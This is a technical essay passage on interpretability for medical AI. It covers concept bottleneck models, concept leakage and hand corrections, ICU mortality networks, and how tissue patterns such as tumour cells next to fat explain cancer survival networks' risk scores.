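Instead of searching a trained network for named concepts, one can train it to have them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), one part of the network, g, predicts a list of concepts ĉ = g(x) from the input, and another, f, predicts the outcome from that list alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). The training data must include the true concepts c. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

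- Independent: g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the outcome from the true concepts.
- Sequential: g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- Joint: both learn at once, minimising the outcome's error plus λ times the concepts' error.

They tested these on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. For the birds, f was a single linear layer, so the attributes were the penultimate layer. For the knees, f was a small nonlinear network, so the concepts came before the penultimate layer.

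| Training | Error in arthritis grade (0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy somewhat on birds but not on X-rays. It also predicted concepts better than linear probes on an ordinary network, getting 3% of bird attributes wrong while the probes got 9% wrong. If someone knows in advance which concepts matter, training a network to predict them works better than looking for them afterward.

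But the X-ray result may not generalize to prognosis. Radiologists grade arthritis using these same concepts, so the list covers nearly everything the grade depends on, whereas no such list determines whether a patient will be alive in a year.

### Correcting a concept by hand

The design's main attraction is that a user can overrule the network's value for a concept. This is an ablation in which an expert supplies the replacement value. Suppose a linear f computes severity as 1.5 × narrowing + 1.0 × spurs, and the network predicts 0.8 for narrowing and 0.6 for spurs, giving a severity of 1.8. If a radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an artefact and sets its value to 0, the severity falls to 1.2.

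Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten reduced the error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Independently trained networks did best once all ten were correct, because their f had learned from true concepts. But in a joint network with a very small λ, using the true values slightly increased the error. Although that layer still had a unit labelled for each concept, f had learned to use other information in it.

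A correction changes only the network's estimate of a patient's condition. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may help predict arthritis without causing it. If the network wrongly classifies a knee as swollen, correcting that error can improve its prediction, but reducing the swelling in a swollen knee wouldn't cure the arthritis.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people use and correct a model's concepts in two studies with 705 people. Participants sorted either emails into real and fraudulent or birds into two kinds of sparrow. On the birds, people were right 73% of the time alone, 79% when they saw the model's answer, 82% when they also saw its concepts, and 83% when they could change those concepts. The differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant.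 About a third of those who could change concepts never did. The rest were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer, but they may also have been more motivated. Changing concepts didn't improve accuracy on the emails, where the concepts were vaguer (such as "time pressure"). The participants weren't experts, and doctors might behave differently.

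### Information that leaks past the names

A concept's predicted value is usually a number between 0 and 1, so it can carry more information than a yes or no. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes a task of telling odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that included no 4s or 5s. The correct answer for both concepts was always "no", which gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A network trained first on the concepts and then on the task was still right 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its probabilities for 4 and 5 reflected what each digit looked like, and the part of the network trained on the task learned to use them.

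Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ carry about the outcome y beyond what the true concepts c already reveal:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about y.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the outcome was whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. When one of these was positive and the other negative, the third number decided the outcome, so a model given only the true concepts could not predict it reliably and reached an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999 because it had encoded the third number in the values of the other two concepts. Its explanations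 would have seemed to show that two concepts were enough to predict an outcome that depended on three.

One remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second part. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) states that such models can't leak, by definition, if the concepts are also learned separately from the task. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount about the images, since a long enough pattern of answers narrows down which image it is.

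*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how to check for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the network. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or the outcome, so a network that still predicts well must be getting its information some other way. A label-free bottleneck model, whose concepts don't come from human annotators, leaked strongly in this test.

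A design with a lower leakage score isn't always better. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by how much more their predicted concepts reveal about the outcome than the true concepts do. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052, and a design called ECBM scored 0.002. But ECBM predicts the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts, so it doesn't rely on them to carry extra information.

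Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. A bottleneck without leakage can be accurate only if the concepts are complete, meaning that the input adds almost nothing about the outcome once the concepts are known, or I(y; x | c) ≈ 0. Real lists of concepts rarely meet this condition. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes allowing leakage but training the network to predict well when users supply the true concepts, so that corrections still work. This is reasonable for someone who mainly wants accurate predictions and useful corrections, but less attractive for someone who wants to know why a patient's predicted risk is high, because part of the prediction then depends on information that the named concepts don't capture.

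### Organ failure as a route to the risk of death

Kumar, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Self-explaining Neural Network with Concept-based Explanations for ICU Mortality Prediction*, applied a similar design to 22,944 stays in intensive care, 8.9% of which ended in death. From laboratory tests, vital signs and background information, their network predicts how badly each of six organ systems will fail in the next 24 hours, on a standard clinical scale called SOFA. It also gives each organ score eⱼ a relevance αⱼ between 0 and 1. The predicted probability of death within 24 hours is

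ŷ = σ(α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … + α₆e₆)

where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. (The formula must leave out a constant. Every term is positive or zero, so as printed it could never give a probability below 50%.)

A separate set of layers computes the relevances for each patient from the same hidden vector that produces the organ scores, so the prediction isn't a readout of six named units with fixed weights. Suppose two patients both have predicted scores of 0.5 for all six organs. If the relevances are all 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other, the sums are 0.6 and 2.4, and the second patient's odds of death are about six times as high. This difference comes entirely from the relevances, which anything in the record, such as cancer or old age, could have raised.

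The penultimate layer here consists of the six products αⱼeⱼ, each of which mixes an organ score with other information from the network. Correcting an organ score by hand would change only one factor of its product. Kumar and colleagues show the relevances for one patient who died after 80 hours, in whom attention moved from the liver to the kidneys and then to several organs. They suggest that doctors could use this to understand possible reasons for a death. That would require evidence that the relevances depend on the organs, and a first check would be to hold the organ scores fixed and test whether the relevances alone predict death.

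Kumar and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy compared with a network without the organ scores. Their text gives AUCs of 0.923 with the scores and 0.909 without, but their graph shows 0.909 with them and 0.922 without. The text and graph also differ on precision and recall, so it is unclear whether the organ scores reduce performance.

### Corrections in ordinary networks

Most medical networks have no layer of named concepts. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, devised a way to correct concepts in them anyway, using a small set of examples with concept labels:

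1. Train a probe q to predict the concepts from a layer's activations h.
2. When a user supplies corrected concepts c′, look for new activations h′ that are close to h but make the probe agree with the user. In symbols, minimise λL(q(h′), c′) + d(h, h′), where L is the probe's error, d is the distance and λ sets the balance.
3. Pass h′ through the rest of the network to get the new output.

They measure how well this works by how much the network's error falls when the corrections are true, and call this intervenability.

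At the penultimate layer, the method is closely related to concept activation vectors. For a linear probe with output v·h, the smallest edit that makes the probe give c′ is

h′ = h + [(c′ − v·h) / ‖v‖²] v

so the logit of class k changes by (c′ − v·h)(Wₖ·v)/‖v‖². The sign depends on Wₖ·v, the same product that decides a TCAV score, and the edit inherits the same weakness. In the earlier example with snow and bright light, the best snow detector was (1, −1) and the class had readout weights of 0.5 and 1.0. Adding snow to the photograph raised the logit by 0.5. Telling the network that there is snow, by raising the probe's output by 1, moves the activations by (0.5, −0.5) and lowers the logit by 0.25. A true correction can therefore push a prediction the wrong way, even in a network that uses the concept properly.

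Laguna and colleagues found that corrections improved the predictions of ordinary networks on animal photographs but not on chest X-rays. The X-ray task was to tell whether an image showed any abnormal finding, and the concepts were 13 specific labels taken from radiologists' reports. The failure is surprising because knowing the individual findings should almost determine the answer. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the network may have relied on other signs. The probes were also mediocre, with an average AUC of 0.74, so some of the edits may have changed the wrong thing.

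They then retrained the layers after the edited one so that the network would predict well from corrected activations. After retraining, the chest X-ray network responded to corrections better than a concept bottleneck did, and its AUC without corrections rose from 0.789 to 0.808, compared with 0.765 for the bottleneck. The retraining needs far fewer concept labels than building a bottleneck from the start. It leaves the edited layer unchanged but alters how later layers use it, so a hospital that wants to know whether its existing network relies on a finding has to test the network before retraining it.

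## Cancer survival models and the tissue patterns behind their scores

Several research groups have trained networks to predict cancer patients' survival from slides of their tumours. In the best-known case, researchers traced much of a network's risk score to visible tissue patterns, and two pathologists later learned to score one of these patterns by eye. But the researchers never looked for the pattern in the network's penultimate layer, so the discovery shows more about tumours than about the network.

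### Risk scores and censored patients

Many patients in a cancer study are still alive when it ends, and others drop out earlier. For these censored patients, researchers know only that they survived for at least a certain time. The Cox loss, which compares each patient who died with those still under observation, can use them until they leave. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, write the quantity that training maximises as

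∏ᵢ exp(f(Xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(f(Xⱼ))

Here f(X) is a patient's risk score. The product runs over the patients i who died, and each sum runs over the patients j who were still under observation when i died, including i. Take four patients:

| Patient | Outcome | exp(f) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Died in month 12 | 2 |
| B | Last seen alive in month 20 | 1 |
| C | Died in month 30 | 4 |
| D | Alive in month 60 | 1 |

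When A died, all four were under observation, so A's fraction is 2/8. When C died, B had left, so C's fraction is 4/5. The product is 0.2, and training would increase it by raising A's score relative to the others.

The usual measure of success is the concordance index, or C-index. It is the fraction of patient pairs in which the patient who died first had the higher score, counting only pairs where we know who died first. This example has four such pairs, A with each of the others and C with D. The model ranks three of them correctly, for a C-index of 0.75, while guessing would give 0.5. B and C don't form a pair because B may have died before or after month 30.

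A network with one output has one row of readout weights, so its score is f = w·h and each penultimate unit has a single signed weight. If a unit's weight is positive, more activation raises the score for every patient. Because it has only one row, a survival model also avoids a problem that classifiers have, where the weights for a single class are partly arbitrary.

The signs of the weights can still mislead. Suppose one unit responds to fat and has a weight of −0.5, while another responds to tumour cells next to fat and has a weight of 1.5. Tumour next to fat activates both units by 1 and raises the score by 1.0, but the fat unit looks protective by itself because its weight is negative. If training has also pushed the patients' vectors close to a single line, as can happen in networks with one output, many units will correlate with the risk score regardless of what else they respond to.

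### Two networks in one study

Wulczyn and colleagues developed their system on 3,652 cases of stage II or III colorectal cancer from Graz, Austria. The network turns small patches of the tumour region into vectors, averages them and applies one linear layer to the result, so the averaged vector is the penultimate layer. The final system combined five such networks. Its AUC for predicting death from the cancer within five years was 0.70 in 1,239 held-out cases and 0.69 in 738 more recent cases from the same hospital. Nine clinical features, such as age and how far the tumour had spread, had an AUC of about 0.68 on their own. Adding the system's score raised this to 0.73 in the held-out cases and 0.72 in the more recent ones.

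These clinical features explained only 18% of the variance in the network's scores. To explain more, Wulczyn and colleagues described the tissue itself:

1. They ran 100,000 tumour patches through an image-similarity model and sorted the resulting vectors into 200 clusters.
2. They assigned every tumour patch in the validation cases to the nearest cluster.
3. For each case, they calculated the percentage of patches in each cluster.
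4. They used these percentages in a linear regression to predict the survival network's score.

The 200 percentages explained 73% of the variance in the first validation set and 80% in the second. Ten of them alone explained 57% and 61%. The study adjusts these figures for the number of predictors, because 200 random predictors would explain about 27% of the variance in 738 cases.

The image-similarity model in step 1 was a separate network trained on ordinary photographs, with no survival data. The clusters match the survival network's output, but because they come from a different model, they don't show that any unit or direction in the survival network's penultimate layer represents one of these patterns.

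Part of the match also follows from arithmetic. Because the network averages patch vectors before a linear step, each patch has its own score, and a case's score is the average of its patch scores. Grouped by cluster, this is

f = Σ q₍c₎m₍c₎

where q₍c₎ is the share of the case's patches in cluster c and m₍c₎ is their average score. If m₍c₎ were the same in every case, the shares would explain the score completely, whatever the network had learned. One could estimate how much this matters by training a network on shuffled survival times and running the same regression on its scores.

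One of the ten clusters consists largely of out-of-focus patches rather than a biological pattern. In the first validation set, cases with more of these patches had significantly lower risk scores.

### Tumour cells next to fat

The cluster with the highest risk contains small groups of moderately to poorly differentiated tumour cells (cells that have lost much of their normal structure) next to fat. Wulczyn and colleagues call it the tumour-adipose feature, or TAF. Its patches had an average score of 2.76, while no other cluster averaged more than 0.97. Patches in which tumour cells had invaded blood or lymph vessels, a known sign of higher risk, averaged 1.03.

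Three claims about TAF need different evidence. TAF predicts survival if patients with more of it die sooner. It explains the network's score if patients with more of it get higher scores. The network uses TAF if changing only that pattern in a slide changes the score.

There is good evidence that TAF predicts survival. The percentage of TAF patches alone had an AUC of 0.66 and 0.68 in the two validation sets, close to the whole network's 0.70 and 0.69. TAF also predicted survival among tumours that had reached the same depth, which suggests that it isn't just a sign of a tumour deep enough to reach the fat beyond the muscle of the bowel wall.

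The patch scores are partial evidence that the network uses TAF. TAF patches averaged 2.76 and ordinary tumour patches −0.46, so replacing a tenth of a case's ordinary patches with TAF patches would raise its score by about 0.1 × (2.76 + 0.46) = 0.32. The network certainly uses these patches, but each is half a millimetre wide and contains more than one feature, so the tumour cells might account for the high score without the fat. Two other clusters are some evidence against this, since they contain small groups of high-grade tumour cells in connective tissue and averaged only 0.74. But those patches may differ from TAF patches in other ways.

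### Can pathologists use it?

Five of the study's own researchers, two of them pathologists, practised on labelled examples and then sorted 200 new patches into TAF and not TAF. They agreed with the clustering on 87.0% to 95.5% of the patches.

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) reports a harder test, in which two pathologists in Monza, Italy, examined glass slides from 258 patients under a microscope without knowing the patients' outcomes. They rated TAF as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread. They agreed on the exact rating in 72% of cases and on whether TAF was widespread in 90% (a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). According to the study, this is at least in line with agreement on established features such as invasion of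 vessels.

| Rating, adjusted for stage | Hazard ratio, death from any cause | Hazard ratio, death from colon cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Several places or widespread, against the rest | 1.55 (1.07 to 2.25) | 1.86 (0.95 to 3.62) |
| Widespread, against absent | 1.87 (1.23 to 2.85) | 2.29 (1.09 to 4.70) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The planned main comparison, in the first row, was significant for death from any cause but not for death from colon cancer, which the network had learned to predict. Only 36 of the 123 deaths counted as colon cancer deaths, so the study had little power to detect an effect on these deaths. Patients with TAF in one or several places died at about the same rate as those without it, so the extra risk was limited to patients with widespread TAF.

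Pathologists had independently described a similar pattern, in which tumour cells touch fat cells directly. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 175 TAF patches published with the original study and found direct contact in 117 of them, compared with none of 125 patches without TAF. In many of the other TAF patches, a layer of connective tissue or inflammation separated the tumour from the fat. A few contained no tumour next to fat, only inflammation or nerve tissue that resembled it.

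Reitsam and colleagues then examined 138 colorectal cancers from a public collection, The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), that had no direct contact between tumour and fat cells. The 45 patients with TAF did not have significantly shorter survival than the other 93. Reitsam and colleagues suggest that contact may matter more than closeness, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect of closeness. A meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (2026), supports contact as a sign of poor outcome in colorectal cancer, but every study it includes was retrospective.

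The network may respond to closeness even if contact is what matters for patients. Comparing its scores for the 117 patches with contact and the 58 without would be a first check that needs no new slides.

### A shortcut in the same archive

*Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (Krogue, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of clustering to predict whether colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. One of the selected clusters also contained fat, with inflammatory cells and occasional tumour cells. At Stanford, a hospital that had supplied no training data, adding five clusters to the clinical features raised the AUC from 0.716 to 0.740. The 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.048.

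An early version of Krogue and colleagues' model had learned a shortcut. The Graz archive had scanned most of its stage II training slides before its stage III slides, and the model predicted more spread for slides scanned after a certain date. They noticed because the predictions rose after that date even among patients whose cancer had not spread. They never found out what had changed in the images, so they dropped the earlier slides from training.

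Wulczyn and colleagues trained on slides from the same archive. Stage III patients die more often, so the scan date could have helped their network too. It can't explain all of the network's performance, because the AUC within stage II alone was 0.68 and 0.66. But a list of tissue clusters wouldn't reveal such a shortcut, because nobody can see it in the images.

### Which vectors do the concepts describe?

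Other studies have described vectors closer to the prediction. *Radiomics-guided deep neural networks stratify lung adenocarcinoma prognosis from CT scans* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compared late-layer features with standard radiology measurements. *Explainable histomorphology-based survival prediction of glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype* (Redlich, Feuerhake and colleagues, 2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to brain tumour slides. *SAGE* (Lamane, Diab and colleagues, 2026) matched survival scores in seven cancers to phrases such as "necrosis". *CLEAR-HPV* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) looked for concepts in a network that detects human papillomavirus (HPV) in tumours.

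| Study | Vectors the concepts describe | Patients tested | Performance | Performance on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wulczyn and colleagues | Another model's | 1,239 and 738 | AUC 0.70 and 0.69 | None |
| Cho and colleagues | The survival readout's inputs | 185 | C-index 0.76 | C-index 0.77 (70 patients) |
| Redlich and colleagues | The survival model's inputs | 533 | AUC 0.67 | None |
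| Lamane and colleagues | The survival model's inputs, weighted by its attention | 3,411 | C-index 0.53 to 0.77 | None |
| CLEAR-HPV | The network's own | 102 | AUC 0.86 for HPV | AUC 0.68 for HPV (cervical cancer) |

Cho and colleagues used three networks trained on ordinary photographs, without retraining them. For each lung tumour, they recorded the values of a late layer and kept those that had a correlation above 0.4 with at least one of 78 formulas for the tumour's shape, brightness, texture or margin. They then fitted a Cox model with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. With the object detector YOLO, this left three of 65,280 values. These three form the penultimate layer of the new survival model, with weights of −0.04, −0.06 and 0.55.

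The value with the largest weight, 0.55, has the weakest explanation. It passed the 0.4 threshold for a single texture measurement, with a correlation of 0.401, so that measurement leaves 84% of its variance unexplained. The other two values each passed for at least 14 radiology measurements, with correlations as strong as −0.57. Because the filter kept only values that correlated with some radiology measurement, the result doesn't show that such networks generally represent tumours in a radiologist's terms.

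The external result is promising but is based on 14 deaths. On the same patients, the other two networks had C-indexes of 0.71 and 0.68. Cho and colleagues justified the 0.4 threshold partly by noting that 0.3 and 0.5 gave weaker results in these patients, so the external test was not fully independent.

### Patterns that explain a failing score

Redlich and colleagues studied 720 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, from three German hospitals. They trained a model to distinguish patients who died within 180 days from those who lived at least 360 days, using vectors from Virchow2, a large network pretrained on pathology slides. The model scores each small tile of a slide and adds up the scores, weighted by an attention step, so each tile's contribution to the total can be calculated exactly.

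To identify the tissue in the important tiles, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on Virchow2 vectors from 1,878 other slides. The autoencoder represents each vector using eight of 7,680 directions. They selected the 24 directions whose activity differed most between tiles that counted towards shorter survival and those that counted towards longer survival. Three neuropathologists looked at examples for each direction and found that 21 of the directions matched a clear, uniform type of tissue. Dead tissue and bleeding were associated with shorter predicted survival, while densely packed tumour and the tumour's thinly infiltrated edge were associated with longer predicted survival.

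The model's AUC was 0.73 and 0.72 at two hospitals but 0.44 at the third, which is no better than guessing. Yet at all three hospitals, the neuropathologists' interpretations of the tissue patterns held, and the patterns were related to the model's score in mostly similar ways. A tissue pattern can therefore explain a score well even in patients whose survival the score does not predict.

The link between dense tumour and longer survival surprised the researchers, because high cell density is a bad sign in many cancers. They suggest that dense tumours may respond better to treatment, or that surgery confounds the link. Removing more of a tumour tends to prolong survival, and surgeons who do so may also send the pathologist more solid tumour, in which case the link would partly reflect how much tumour the surgeon removed.

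### Phrases as directions

Lamane and colleagues used CONCH, a model that places pathology images and text in the same vector space. Their survival model gives each patch i of a slide a weight aᵢ and sums the weighted image vectors into one slide vector z. The slide's score for concept j is Sⱼ = Σ aᵢsᵢⱼ, where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between patch i and the phrase for concept j. They correlated each Sⱼ with predicted survival across patients.

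If all the vectors have length 1, Sⱼ is the dot product of z with the phrase's vector tⱼ. Each phrase then defines a direction in the space of z, like a concept activation vector but obtained without example images. If a single linear map with weights w followed z, w·tⱼ would give the effect on the output of moving z in that direction. A correlation between Sⱼ and the prediction is weaker evidence of such an effect, because the two can be correlated even when w·tⱼ is zero.

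In kidney cancer, where the survival model worked best, the score for "endothelial cells" (which line blood vessels) had a correlation of 0.83 with predicted survival. This fits earlier findings that kidney tumours rich in blood vessels have a better prognosis. Across all cancers, "hypercellularity" had the second-strongest association with longer predicted survival. The researchers found dense groups of immune cells in the patches behind this result, so "hypercellularity" was a poor name for the pattern. They describe such associations as sources of hypotheses, not as causes.

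They also trained a survival model on the similarity scores alone, in effect a concept bottleneck without human labels. Its average C-index was 0.625, the same as the original model's. The similarities therefore contain prognostic information, but the original model does not necessarily use the same information. The bottleneck also has far more than 25 inputs per patch. Each of the 25 concepts had 22 phrasings, each scored separately, so every patch had 550 scores, and small differences between phrasings could carry information beyond the named concepts.

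### Clusters in the network's own layer

Of these studies, *CLEAR-HPV* comes closest to finding concepts in a penultimate layer. Qin and colleagues took the tile vectors that a trained HPV classifier computes just before it combines them into one vector for the slide, and grouped them into ten clusters. They then described each slide by the share of its tiles in each cluster. A simple rule applied to these shares had an AUC of 0.84 or 0.89, depending on the version, compared with 0.86 for the full network.

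The combined vector is a weighted average of tile vectors, so it lies in the same space as the clusters. If μ₍c₎ is the centre of cluster c and q₍c₎ is its share after weighting, then

h ≈ Σ q₍c₎μ₍c₎ and w·h ≈ Σ q₍c₎(w·μ₍c₎)

When a linear readout follows, each cluster therefore has an approximate signed contribution to the prediction. Their rule for predicting HPV status from the shares added no trained parameters and doesn't give these contributions, but anyone with the network's weights could calculate them.

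HPV-positive tumours had more tissue made of small, dark, tightly packed cells, and HPV-negative tumours had more tissue that produced keratin. The first pattern was also more common in patients who survived, and the second in those who died. But the network was not trained to predict survival, and patients with HPV-positive tumours generally live longer, so both patterns may be linked to survival only because they indicate HPV status. Repeating the comparison among HPV-negative patients alone would test this.

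### Changing the tissue and asking again

None of the work so far changed the tissue to see whether the prediction followed. The same group has published a method that does, though not yet for survival. Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, edit a slide in five steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 directions on vectors from 141 million tissue tiles.
2. Find the direction that is most active in the target class (such as tumour) compared with the original class (such as normal tissue). Average the autoencoder's full output for the ten tiles that activate this direction most. This average is the prototype.
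3. Choose the tiles to which the classifier pays most attention, and move each tile's autoencoder output z towards the prototype p, as z′ = (1 − s)z + sp.
4. Convert z′ back into an ordinary tile vector, mix it with the original vector, and use an image generator to turn the result into new tissue that fits its surroundings.
5. Run the edited slide through the same unchanged classifier.

They tested nine changes on 134 slides. Editing about 6% of the tiles to make normal colon tissue look like tumour raised the predicted probability of tumour to nearly 100%. Making HPV-positive tissue look HPV-negative required editing 50% of the tiles to have a similar effect. In the opposite direction, the probability passed 50% only after they edited half the tiles, and it reached about 70% after they edited all of them.

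An image generator can also add faint signals that change a prediction without changing the visible tissue. To check for this, six pathologists compared edited and original images without knowing which was which. They chose the edited image as looking more like the target class in 58 of 60 judgements, so the edits did change the visible tissue as intended.

The method still doesn't isolate one concept. Altering a single direction of the autoencoder often caused unintended changes or damaged the images, so the researchers used the prototype instead. But the prototype includes everything its ten tiles have in common. The researchers also chose the direction for its association with the target class, so we would expect any working classifier to shift towards that class. Moving the same tiles towards an unrelated prototype would show how much of the effect depends on the chosen pattern.

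For the tumour-adipose feature, a suitable edit would insert a thin band of connective tissue between the tumour cells and the fat, leaving both unchanged. If the patch scores fell from around 2.76 towards 0.74, the average for similar tumour cells in connective tissue, the network would be using the contact between tumour and fat. If the scores hardly moved, it would be responding to something else in those patches. Wulczyn and colleagues' network averages over a patient's patches, so the patient's score would change by the average change across all of them. No one appears to have run such a test on a survival model.
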